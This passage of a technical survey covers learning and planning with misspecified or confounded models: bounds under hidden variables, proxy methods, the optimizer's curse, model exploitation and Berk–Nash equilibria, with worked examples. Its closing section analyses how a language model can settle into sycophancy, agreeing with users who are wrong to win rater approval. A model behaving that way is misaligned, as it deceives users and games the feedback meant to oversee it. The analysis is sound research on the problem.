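If the analyst trusts the figure of 0.6 for Slow, the conclusion that Fast is better holds up to a Γ of about 4.9. The actual operator's Γ is 19, and the range it allows includes the true rate of 0.55. The log does not contain Γ, so an engineer who guessed that wear affected the operator's choices by at most a factor of 4 would confidently recommend the worse setting.

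Sequences of decisions are harder. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) studies how to estimate the value of a new policy from data that another policy produced. It defines Γ slightly differently, comparing the odds under any two values of the hidden variable. By that definition, the factory operator's Γ is 19 × 19 = 361.

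A simple example shows how small biases accumulate. A hidden coin toss alone determines whether an episode's reward is 1 or 0. The actions have no effect, so the true value of always choosing action 1 is 0.5. At every step, the old policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.59 if the reward will be 1 and 0.41 if it will be 0, which corresponds to Γ = 2. An episode in which the old policy chose action 1 at all T steps is therefore Γ^(T/2) times as likely if the reward is 1. With one decision, the standard estimate of the value of action 1 is 0.59. With ten decisions, the factor is 32 and the estimate is 0.97, while the estimate for always choosing the other action is 0.03. The factor grows exponentially with the number of confounded decisions, and unlimited data would not change it.

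Namkoong and colleagues conclude that standard estimates are almost always open to doubt if a hidden variable can affect every decision. They therefore develop bounds for cases where the variable affects only one decision, at a known time. Their main example is sepsis, where a patient's other illnesses, often missing from the record, may influence whether the doctor gives antibiotics on arrival. They assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

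They tested the bounds in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. Episodes lasted at most five steps, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. They compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that withholds them; both act optimally afterwards. Giving antibiotics is better in the simulator, but standard estimates exaggerated its advantage when the data were generated with Γ = 2. When they generated data with Γ = 5, their bounds still showed that giving antibiotics was better for every assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which reweights every outcome by the worst possible factor, showed this only up to 1.75.

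The second test used a simulator of speech therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One policy starts with a therapist and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks if progress is slow. The other uses the device throughout. The simulated clinicians gave the device at week 12 to children they thought would benefit, judging partly from impressions that nobody recorded.

In one version, the policy that starts with a therapist was the worse of the two, but with Γ = 2 the standard estimate ranked it first. The bounds showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. In another version, this policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to an assumed Γ of 4.2. With no confounding in the data, they confirmed it up to an assumed Γ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the cruder bound.

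These results depend on two judgements that the data cannot confirm. The first is the value of Γ, which Namkoong and colleagues say should come from experts such as the doctors who made the decisions. In the sepsis test, 5.6 was only slightly above the true value of 5, and the researchers knew the true value only because they had chosen it. The second is that only one decision was confounded. The factory's operator sees the wear before every run, so this assumption would fail there. Extending the bounds to between two and five confounded decisions leads to optimisation problems that their method cannot handle.

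### Hidden variables that persist and ones drawn afresh

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds a policy's long-run average reward when the hidden variable may have influenced every logged action. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value in the range corresponds to some environment compatible with the log and the chosen Γ. More data makes the estimated range more accurate but does not shrink it to a single value.

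The approach requires an assumption about the hidden variable, called memoryless confounding. If a new policy visits some observed state twice as often as the old one did, it must visit that state twice as often for every value of the hidden variable. This holds if the hidden variable takes a fresh random value at each step, like the wind in the paper's test on a small grid. In that test, the old policy could sense the wind and steer away from penalty squares, but the new policy could not.

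Kallus and Zhou also count a fixed personal characteristic as compatible with their assumption. Bruns-Smith takes the assumption to mean that the hidden variable is drawn anew at each step, and treats persistent variables as a separate problem. Bruns-Smith's narrower reading seems safer. If a new treatment keeps robust patients out of the critical state but does little for frail ones, frail patients will make up a larger share of visits to that state, and the assumption will fail.

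To see how much it matters whether the hidden variable persists, Bruns-Smith compared lower bounds on the value of a new policy in four test problems where only the first decision was confounded. The bounds of Namkoong and colleagues allow the variable to persist, while Bruns-Smith's assume it is drawn afresh at each step.

| Test problem | Estimate that ignores confounding | Lower bound if the variable may persist | Lower bound with fresh draws |
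|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
| Mountain car | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 |
| Gridworld | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |

The bounds that allow persistence are too low to be of much use. But persistence may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also define Γ and estimate values differently. When both methods used the same Γ, the persistent bounds improved in the first two problems but remained unusable in the other two. Namkoong and colleagues had themselves found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, and the mountain car problem has 20.

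Knowledge of the environment can narrow the bounds. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, on how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of each next state. In the gridworld, a limit of 2 was enough to guarantee that the new policy beat the old one for every Γ tested, up to 10, while without it the guarantee failed before Γ reached 3. The bounds still widen as the number of steps grows. An expert also has to supply this limit, since the log records outcomes only for the mixture of hidden values that the old policy produced.

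Kallus and Zhou recommend using such bounds to decide where to collect more data or run a randomised trial, and warn against treating them as a substitute for either.

### Removing the bias with proxies

Bounds are unnecessary if the log contains good enough proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. Suppose each machine has an unreliable warning light that comes on for 20% of sound machines and 80% of worn ones. The operator ignores it, but the log records it. Of the 865 good parts made on Fast, 179 came from machines with the light on. If g_s of the good parts came from sound machines and g_w from worn ones, then

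0.2 g_s + 0.8 g_w = 179 and g_s + g_w = 865.

The solution is g_s = 855 and g_w = 10. The same calculation for all 1,000 Fast runs gives 950 on sound machines and 50 on worn ones, so the success rates are 855/950 = 0.9 and 10/50 = 0.2. Across the whole factory the light is on for half the machines, so half are sound. The interventional rate is therefore 0.55, calculated without inspecting any machine.

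The equations have a unique solution only because the light comes on at different rates for sound and worn machines. In matrix terms, the table of those rates must be invertible. If the rates were 49% and 51%, the calculation would involve dividing by 0.02, and a small sampling error would produce a large error in the answer. The light must also depend on wear alone. If it came on more often on Fast, for example, the solution would be wrong, and the error might be undetectable in a log without wear measurements.

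Here the analyst knew the light's error rates. Proxy-based methods, also called proximal methods, usually don't require known error rates because they use two proxies that are related to each other only through the hidden variable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* uses a patient's previous and current recorded states as the two proxies for unrecorded risk. The method combines them in a chain of matrices, one for each time step, to recover the reward that a new policy would earn. It requires two kinds of matrix to be invertible. An analyst can use the log to check the first kind, which relates successive observations, but not the second, which relates the previous observation to the full state, including the hidden part.

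The method does not work if the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the current value. The variable must therefore persist across steps, and this kind of persistence is also what makes the bounds so wide.

It also removes confounding from the rewards but not from the transition probabilities, which are still averages over the hidden variable under the old policy. The paper tests this combination in a simulated intensive care unit with four health states, three treatment levels and two unrecorded risk profiles, over nine hours.

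Over 1,000 episodes, the policy from the corrected model had an estimated return about 1.4% higher than the policy from an ordinary model. The ordinary model predicted one step ahead well, but its errors grew quickly over longer predictions, and the corrected model was more accurate from the second step on.

The gain in return is small, and the example does not meet the paper's conditions. Four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, but the log contains only four distinct values. The matrix relating them is eight by four, so it is not square and cannot be inverted. The proof therefore does not cover this example, though the simulation shows that the method can help in practice. In general, proxies need at least as many distinguishable values as the hidden variable they stand in for.

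### Combining data from different populations

Sometimes no single log contains enough information, but several logs do between them. Liao and colleagues study how to choose a policy for one population using data from others. In their simplest case, without confounding, one source has the right outcome probabilities given some extra variable w, and another has the right distribution of w. The target is then

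Σ_w P₂(w | x) P₁(y | x, a, w),

where the subscripts identify the sources. For the factory that took over a second plant, measurements at the first plant could show how sound and worn machines perform on Fast, and a survey could show how many of the second plant's machines are sound. Together they would give the second plant's success rate on Fast before anyone there had used that setting.

When hidden variables confound the logs, each part of this formula needs a correction first. Liao and colleagues use proxies and instruments, which are variables that influence the action but affect the outcome only through it. A staff rota could serve as an instrument if some operators favour Fast more than others and the rota is otherwise unrelated to the quality of the parts. Their method finds functions of the recorded variables that replace the missing causal quantities. It then chooses the policy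 with the best worst-case value given the remaining statistical uncertainty. They extend the method from single decisions to sequences, where it must recover both rewards and transitions.

These methods need a condition called completeness, which plays the role of invertibility when variables are continuous. They also require the instrument to have no other connection to the outcome. A rota that put the most experienced operators on the newest machines would violate this condition, and a log that recorded neither experience nor machine age might not reveal the problem. Finally, the analyst has to know which parts of the process are the same in both populations. The target population's data usually can't show this, because the analyst is using the other population's data to fill in what the target data lack.

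## How optimisation turns model error into bad policies

Corrections like these rarely remove all of a model's error, and the harm from the remaining error depends on which policy the agent adopts. An optimiser compares many policies and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. A policy can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so the chosen policy's predicted return is usually too high. An error that is small on average across policies can therefore be large for the one the agent uses.

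### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose a machine has ten settings, each of which produces good parts 60% of the time. An agent estimates each rate from 100 runs and picks the setting with the highest estimate. A typical estimate is off by about 5 percentage points, but the highest of the ten averages about 67.5%. On average, the agent expects about 67.5% good parts from the setting it picks and gets 60%.

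Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it would average about 2. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

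Random errors have simple remedies. With 10,000 runs per setting, the agent in the example would overestimate its choice by less than 0.01. It could also get an unbiased estimate by testing the winning setting on new runs.

Neither remedy corrects errors caused by hidden state. Suppose the logged success rates are accurate for nine settings, each of which succeeds 60% of the time. The operator, who could see the wear, chose when to use the tenth, Fast. Fast has a success rate of 86.5% in the log, and would have the same rate in a second log from the same operator, but its interventional probability of success is 55%. The model's error averages only about 3 percentage points across the ten settings, but all of it is in Fast, which the agent chooses even though it is the worst of the ten.

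Hidden state can also make an action look worse than it is, so the agent ignores a good option and may never discover the error. But when the log comes from a competent policy, as in the FuzzyBear example, the model tends to overestimate how good actions are.

Noise that changes every time is much less harmful than a consistent error. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. They prove that zero-mean reward noise does not bias the direction in which the policy changes. The noise only makes each update less precise, and averaging over more simulated episodes reduces that imprecision.

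### An accurate model with a worthless recommendation

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a model's accuracy guarantees little. In their example, an analyst chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to a peak at level t₀, then falls to 0 at level 1. The analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen levels but fits a straight line through the origin, so the model is misspecified.

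If t₀ is 0.99 and the peak benefit is 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995. Its mean squared error is 0.0033, about 4% of the variance in the outcomes. The line keeps rising, so the model recommends level 1 and predicts a benefit of 0.995, but the real benefit there is 0. Splitting the data and fitting a separate model to check the recommendation doesn't reveal the error, because both halves give the same line.

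The sudden drop is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues argue that the same failure can occur without one in realistic problems, because having many input variables creates many more small regions where a model can be too optimistic. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise finds the problem much worse for complex policies that tailor actions to detailed individual characteristics.

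Bastani and colleagues simulated a realistic programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations. The chance of finding work depended on the refugee and on the location, but not on the match between them, so no assignment could beat a random one when every location was full. Models trained on the simulated records still predicted employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22–75% using similar methods. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the original research groups found gains with a method that does not rely on an outcome model, so the real gains may not be zero.

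Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a data-driven policy. They found that 53 had used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 had used the same model that chose the policy.

### How small errors add up over time

In sequential problems, a small error at each step can grow into a large error in the return. The simulation lemma limits how large. It compares the real environment with a model that has the same states, actions and discount factor γ, with rewards between 0 and 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as

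|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

- V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s in the real environment, and V̂^π(s) is the return the model predicts.
- ε_R is the model's largest error in expected reward in any state.
- ε_T is its largest transition error in any state. To calculate it for one state, take the difference between the real and predicted probability of each next state, ignore the signs, and add them up.

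Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and ε_T is 0.01, so half a per cent of the probability is misplaced. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. The lemma therefore allows the predicted return to be wrong by almost half the largest possible return, which is 100.

Part of this comes from double counting. The original proof lets the model misplace another half per cent of the probability at every step, even if that probability was already in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr correct this and obtain

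|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The table uses ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01. No better bound is possible from these quantities alone, because the error reaches the bound in at least one environment. In that environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The error is smaller in most environments, so the bound is usually a poor estimate of it.

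The lemma bounds the gap between the predicted and real returns of a single policy. An agent that optimises against the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice that bound, because the predicted return may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. At γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 66 out of 100.

The lemma also depends on the worst error in any state. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2024) presents an algorithm that only needs errors to be small on average over the states its policies visit. Over K episodes, its total loss grows roughly as √K + Kζ, where ζ measures that average error, so the loss per episode approaches about ζ as K grows. Unlike an agent with a fixed model, the algorithm also collects new data with each policy it tries.

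### Reversed rankings

A model can be wrong about every return and still lead to the right choice if it puts the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation in terms of rankings. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

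J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

When the real environment is T and the agent's model is T′, the agent prefers policy π′ even though policy π is better in T. A model learned from the factory's confounded log causes the same kind of reversal, ranking Fast above Slow although Slow is better.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, meaning one that contains at least one policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. Two models are then exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies with close to the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

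The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. Avoiding such pairs requires both returns to rise fastest in the same direction at every policy. Since the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends from a small region to the whole set, so the two rankings must be identical.

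The theorem does not show how much return the agent loses from a reversal. The reversed pair might be two poor policies that the agent would never choose, or two good ones that have nearly the same return. For example, if both policies are within 0.1 of the best return, choosing the wrong one reduces the return by at most 0.1.

Restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety, because model error can reverse the ranking of just two policies. In another of the paper's examples, one action keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. Its transition probabilities are off by only 1 percentage point, but with γ = 0.99 it ranks a policy worth about 50 above one worth 100.

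Faulty reward functions are easier to deal with in this respect than faulty transition models. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for any finite set of policies, some reward function ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions don't guarantee this for transition models. In their counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and a third always falls in between. Every transition model ranks these correctly, so none can produce a different ranking, safe or unsafe. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't a case of exploitation, because even a very inaccurate model would be harmless there.

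### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version in which both models must disagree by more than a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, is at most

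H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. Planning that far with the same tolerance requires a model that misplaces at most about 0.01% of the probability.

This bound is again a worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched randomly generated models and examined two exploitable pairs with γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. The largest reversal was 0.66 in the first pair and 4.35 in the second, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the larger δ had the smaller reversal, so δ alone is a poor predictor of the reversal's size.

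### What carries over when a variable is missing

These results assume that the model and the environment have the same finite set of states and that the agent can always see which state it is in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave partial observability to future work.

Their definition of exploitation still makes sense with hidden state, because it compares only the returns of policies. The first half of the proof also still holds. If a small change to a policy raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, the old and new policies form a reversed pair, whether or not the agent sees the full state. The second half assumes that any policy can be changed gradually into any other with the same return while keeping the return constant. The isolated peaks found by Anderson and Montúfar show that hidden state can make this impossible, so the claim that exploitation is unavoidable would need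 a new proof.

The simulation lemma and the safe horizon are harder to use when the log omits a variable, because the errors they require can't be measured from that log. For the machine that wears out, an averaged model predicted a success rate of 88.5% for a policy that ended at 20%. Such a model can match its log exactly, so its error appears to be zero and planning appears safe over any horizon. The lemma holds if the state includes wear. The reward error for a worn machine on Fast is then 0.885 − 0.2 = 0.685, but measuring it requires knowing which machines were worn.

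*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a planner fails because its model is missing a variable. The planner plays Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit on the bullseye adds 20. In one version, the bullseyes move from side to side. The model predicts each screen from only the previous one, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving.

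The model could predict every pixel perfectly except those around the bullseyes. But when the planner simulated 20 steps ahead, the errors there spread and soon made the predictions useless. The standard training method, which uses only real screens as inputs, failed badly. Talvitie's alternative runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the game's next screen from its own flawed prediction of the current one. This made the simulations more stable and the planning much better.

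Training the reward predictor on the flawed screens as well gave the best results. It worked better than even the game's exact scoring rule, which checks for particular explosions that a flawed simulation may never draw. The agent still had no information about which way the bullseyes were moving, but this did less damage.

### Measured cases from 2026

Recent experiments with larger models show how quickly exploitation can develop. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game with ten heroes and 206 units. Each simulated episode lasted 1,400 time steps. Kieto used the real game to collect data for retraining the model and to test the policy after every update, but never to train the policy directly.

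Two training runs, with learning rates that differed by a factor of six, reached about 30 wins in 60 real games. Both then repeatedly fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates, while the simulated results suggested steady progress. During the collapse in the slower run, simulated reward correlated at only 0.23 with real wins, and no other simulated measure did much better. Kills in real games correlated at 0.84. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the simulation penalised deaths and gave too much reward for safely gaining experience.

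The model had predicted the number of destroyed towers correctly on its training games. But on games played by the final policy, a version of the model from before the continuous retraining predicted 1.79 times the real number. Kieto also trained the same policy further inside two fixed models. The policy's win rate fell from 53% to 49% in the older model, but rose to 58% in a model retrained on the policy's own games.

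These win rates apply only to one side of a lopsided game, in which no policy won from the other side. The main training runs also used only one random seed each. The model received the full state of the game, so ordinary learning errors were enough to cause the collapse without a missing variable.

Language models used as simulators can make similar mistakes. In a text adventure described in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent tried to dance in a closet. The simulator returned a message that dancing was not possible there but still awarded ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points. This single transcript illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

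Optimisation doesn't always exploit model error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. The differences were small across three seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a few steps ahead and replanning at every step, which fits the theoretical case for short horizons.

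### Does a model only need to predict values?

Much of a model's error may be harmless. A robot doesn't need to predict the pattern on the wallpaper, and if a model overestimates the value of every policy by the same amount, optimisation still finds the best one. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' examples, the model replaces 30% of every transition with a jump to a random state, but still correctly ranks all policies whose action probabilities are the same in every state.

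Under the principle of value equivalence, two models are equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same Bellman updates (*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, 2026). A Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Training can aim for this equivalence directly. Value-aware model learning, as Rawat describes it, penalises the model only for errors that change the expected value of the next state.

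There is evidence that some model errors do not harm planning. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) found that prediction errors relevant to the decision predicted how well an agent planned, while an agent with noise only in irrelevant features behaved the same as one with perfect predictions. Talvitie proved that planning can succeed even when the predicted states are wrong, as long as the predicted rewards along the way are close to the real ones. The proof applies to deterministic environments and to simulated action sequences that do not depend on the current state.

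But the more policies and value functions a model has to work for, the fewer of its errors are harmless. An optimiser that searches a large policy set therefore needs a model that is right about nearly everything that affects value, including wear. Changing the training objective cannot supply the missing information about wear. A model trained on the factory's log to predict values would learn the same misleading success rate for Fast as one trained to predict observations.

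Experiments are needed to establish whether a model ranks policies correctly. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for a varied group of robot policies, using 50 simulated and 20 real trials of each, and found a correlation of 0.88. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two other robot world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. A high correlation across a varied group is useful for choosing among those policies, but it is weaker evidence about a policy that an optimiser found by searching the model, as Kieto's collapsing runs show.

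## Why more data can leave the model wrong

An agent that keeps learning while it acts can correct some of its errors, because a policy that does worse than the model predicted produces data that contradict the model. But however much data the agent collects, it can only choose among the models it can represent. If none of them is correct, it usually ends up with the one closest to the truth on the data it has, and those data depend on how it acts.

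### The closest wrong model

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a learner considers only two possibilities, 25% and 75%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of 75% by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The learner is almost certain of a false model, and further tosses will make it more certain.

When the data are independent draws, a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Berk proved this in 1966, and Ghosh explains it in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2025). The closest model may still be right about what matters. In one of Ghosh's examples, the learner assumes the wrong shape for the noise in a process but correctly learns how strongly each value depends on the one before.

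In reinforcement learning, the data also depend on the policy. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, therefore weight the divergence by how often the agent encounters each situation. Let m(s, a) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let T_θ be the model with parameters θ. The weighted divergence is

K(m, θ) = Σ_{s,a} m(s, a) Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) ln [T(s′ | s, a) / T_θ(s′ | s, a)].

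The inner sum measures how badly the model predicts what follows one state and action. The outer sum averages this error over the agent's experience, so errors about actions the agent never takes have no effect on the average.

A policy π and a distribution m form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief over the models meets three conditions together with them:

- π is optimal if the agent treats its belief as fixed and plans with the average of the models, weighted by that belief.
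- The belief gives weight only to models that minimise K(m, θ).
- m is a long-run distribution that π produces in the real environment.

The agent then does the best it can according to its model, and no other model it can represent fits its data better. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the models meet mild conditions. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023), in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the proof to many problems with continuous states and actions.

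### The machine that wears out

In the machine example, each run on Fast wears the machine out with probability 0.1, and each run on Slow restores it with probability 0.5. Suppose an agent controls many of these machines, all sound at first, and gives them all the same setting. It knows that Slow succeeds 60% of the time and assumes that Fast also has a constant success rate, which it estimates by averaging all Fast runs so far.

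The agent starts with Fast, which succeeds 90% of the time in the first round. The rate drops below 0.6 in the seventh round, but the early successes keep the agent's average higher until the fourteenth, when it falls to 0.586. The agent then switches to Slow and never goes back. After five rounds on Slow, about 98% of the machines are sound again and Fast would succeed 88% of the time. The agent no longer runs anything on Fast, so its estimate stays at 0.586.

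From then on the agent earns 0.6 per run. Choosing Fast at random half the time would earn 0.69, but the agent collects no data that would show this. Its data are self-confirming, in that they agree with its model because the model leads it to avoid Fast. K is zero whatever rate the model assigns to Fast, because the agent never uses it. Esponda and Pouzo's definition strictly requires the true process to be Markov in what the agent observes, and hidden wear violates that requirement, but the agent's policy and its estimates support each other in the same way.

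Forcing the agent to experiment would correct its belief without increasing its reward. The agent would switch back and forth between the settings, like one that keeps refitting its model. The average reward for Fast would stay close to 0.6, the same as for Slow, so the agent would still average about 0.6.

### A worker and a seller

Esponda and Pouzo's job-search example has the same kind of feedback. A worker deciding which wage offers to accept assumes that the chance of an offer is constant, but dismissals are more likely when offers are scarce. Workers learn whether an offer arrives only when they are out of work, and offers tend to be scarce just after a dismissal, so the worker underestimates how common they are and accepts wages that are too low. Accepting more jobs also means spending less time unemployed by choice, when the evidence about offers would be unbiased.

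Suppose good and bad periods are equally common. In good periods, 5% of workers lose their jobs and 80% of the unemployed get an offer; in bad periods, the figures are 15% and 40%. The average chance of an offer is 60%, but it is 50% for somebody who has just lost a job. If wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the worker comes to believe the chance of an offer is about 57% and accepts any wage above 0.47. The best threshold is 0.48, so the mistake is small in this case, though permanent.

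In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist chooses between a low and a high price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist thinks past sales don't affect demand. They show that the price can be too low as well as too high, even though ignoring the future sales lost to a high price would seem to push the price up.

Suppose a product priced at 1 sells 80% of the time after a sale and 60% otherwise, while at 1.20 it sells 70% of the time after a sale and 20% otherwise. A seller who cares only about current profit should charge 1.20 after a sale, for an expected 0.84 instead of 0.80, and should charge 1 otherwise. But a seller who always charges 1 makes a sale in 75% of periods, and occasional trials of 1.20 at random times would succeed only 57.5% of the time. The trials would average 0.69 per period, against 0.75 at a price of 1, so the seller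 keeps charging 1 even after a sale, when 1.20 would earn more.

### When behaviour settles, and what an experiment is worth

A misspecified learner is not guaranteed to converge. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the frequencies of states and actions converge, the belief concentrates on the models that fit those frequencies best. If the policy also converges and the agent is impatient enough, the result is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a patient agent, they also require exhaustive learning, meaning that the agent expects that no action it could take would change its belief. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies when beliefs converge and when feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence keeps them changing.

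The extra condition is necessary because planning with a fixed belief can make an action look better than it is. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, θ is either 0 or 1. Suppose the agent thinks both values are equally likely. It can take a safe 2/3 now, bet directly on θ for an expected 1/2, or pay 1/3 to wait and then choose between a safe 2/3 and a gamble. Waiting leads to one of two situations, and which one occurs reveals θ. In each, the gamble pays 3 only if θ has the value that the situation has just ruled out, so it always pays nothing.

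An agent that plans as if its belief will never change values the gamble at 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values waiting at 0.9 × 1.5 − 1/3 = 1.02 and prefers it to the safe payoff. An agent that expects to learn knows it will turn the gamble down, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.27. Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as the difference that updating makes to the expected future payoff, which is negative here. Learning only removes an expected gain that never existed. This agent's models include the true one, so the effect comes from the sequence of decisions and not from misspecification, though a misspecified agent can face it too. When actions affect only the belief, the value of experimentation is never negative.

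False beliefs about untried actions don't require misspecification either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) is about learners whose mistakes last even though the true model is among those they consider. Distrusting the model may not correct these beliefs. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the players are averse to misspecification, but they have experience only of the actions they have taken, so they still judge untried actions by beliefs formed from that experience.

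Esponda and Pouzo define a perfect Berk–Nash equilibrium to exclude beliefs that survive only because the agent never tests them. Roughly, it is the limit of equilibria in which the agent must take every action with some small probability. In the monopolist example, charging only the low price is an ordinary equilibrium if the seller believes that nothing would sell at the high price. Making the seller occasionally try the high price removes that false belief, but it doesn't remove misspecification, as the machine example shows.

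Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, propose an algorithm that tries candidate models and favours those that fit the resulting data. They tested it on a problem with three states and four candidate models, each a mixture of the true dynamics and random noise. After 1,500 rounds, it was choosing the least noisy model about 82% of the time. But this kind of noise makes a model worse in every situation, so the least noisy candidate fits best under any policy. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can find the best model in the easier case, where behaviour does not affect which model is best.

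### Data that contradict the model

Misspecification can also trap an agent that does try the better action. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, an agent either agrees with the user or corrects them, and a rater then approves or disapproves. The agent's world model assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting the user wins it with probability 1 − θ.

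Let p_A and p_H be the true approval rates for agreeing and for honesty, and let f be the share of answers in which the agent agrees. Minimising the weighted divergence gives

θ = f p_A + (1 − f)(1 − p_H),

and the agent prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose p_A = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, so honesty is better. An agent that agrees 90% of the time arrives at θ = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. It predicts that honest answers will win approval 44% of the time. A tenth of its answers are honest and 80% of those succeed, but no value of θ can fit both rates, and the fit depends mostly on the more common action. With these numbers, an agent that agrees more than 75% of the time will learn to agree always, and one that agrees less often will learn to be honest. More answers in the same proportions would not change θ.

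If raters usually disapprove of both kinds of answer, taking either action makes the other look better, so the agent alternates. Honesty is the only possible long-run outcome when p_H is above 0.5 and p_A is below it. An agent that could represent the two rates separately would need only p_H > p_A to settle on honesty.

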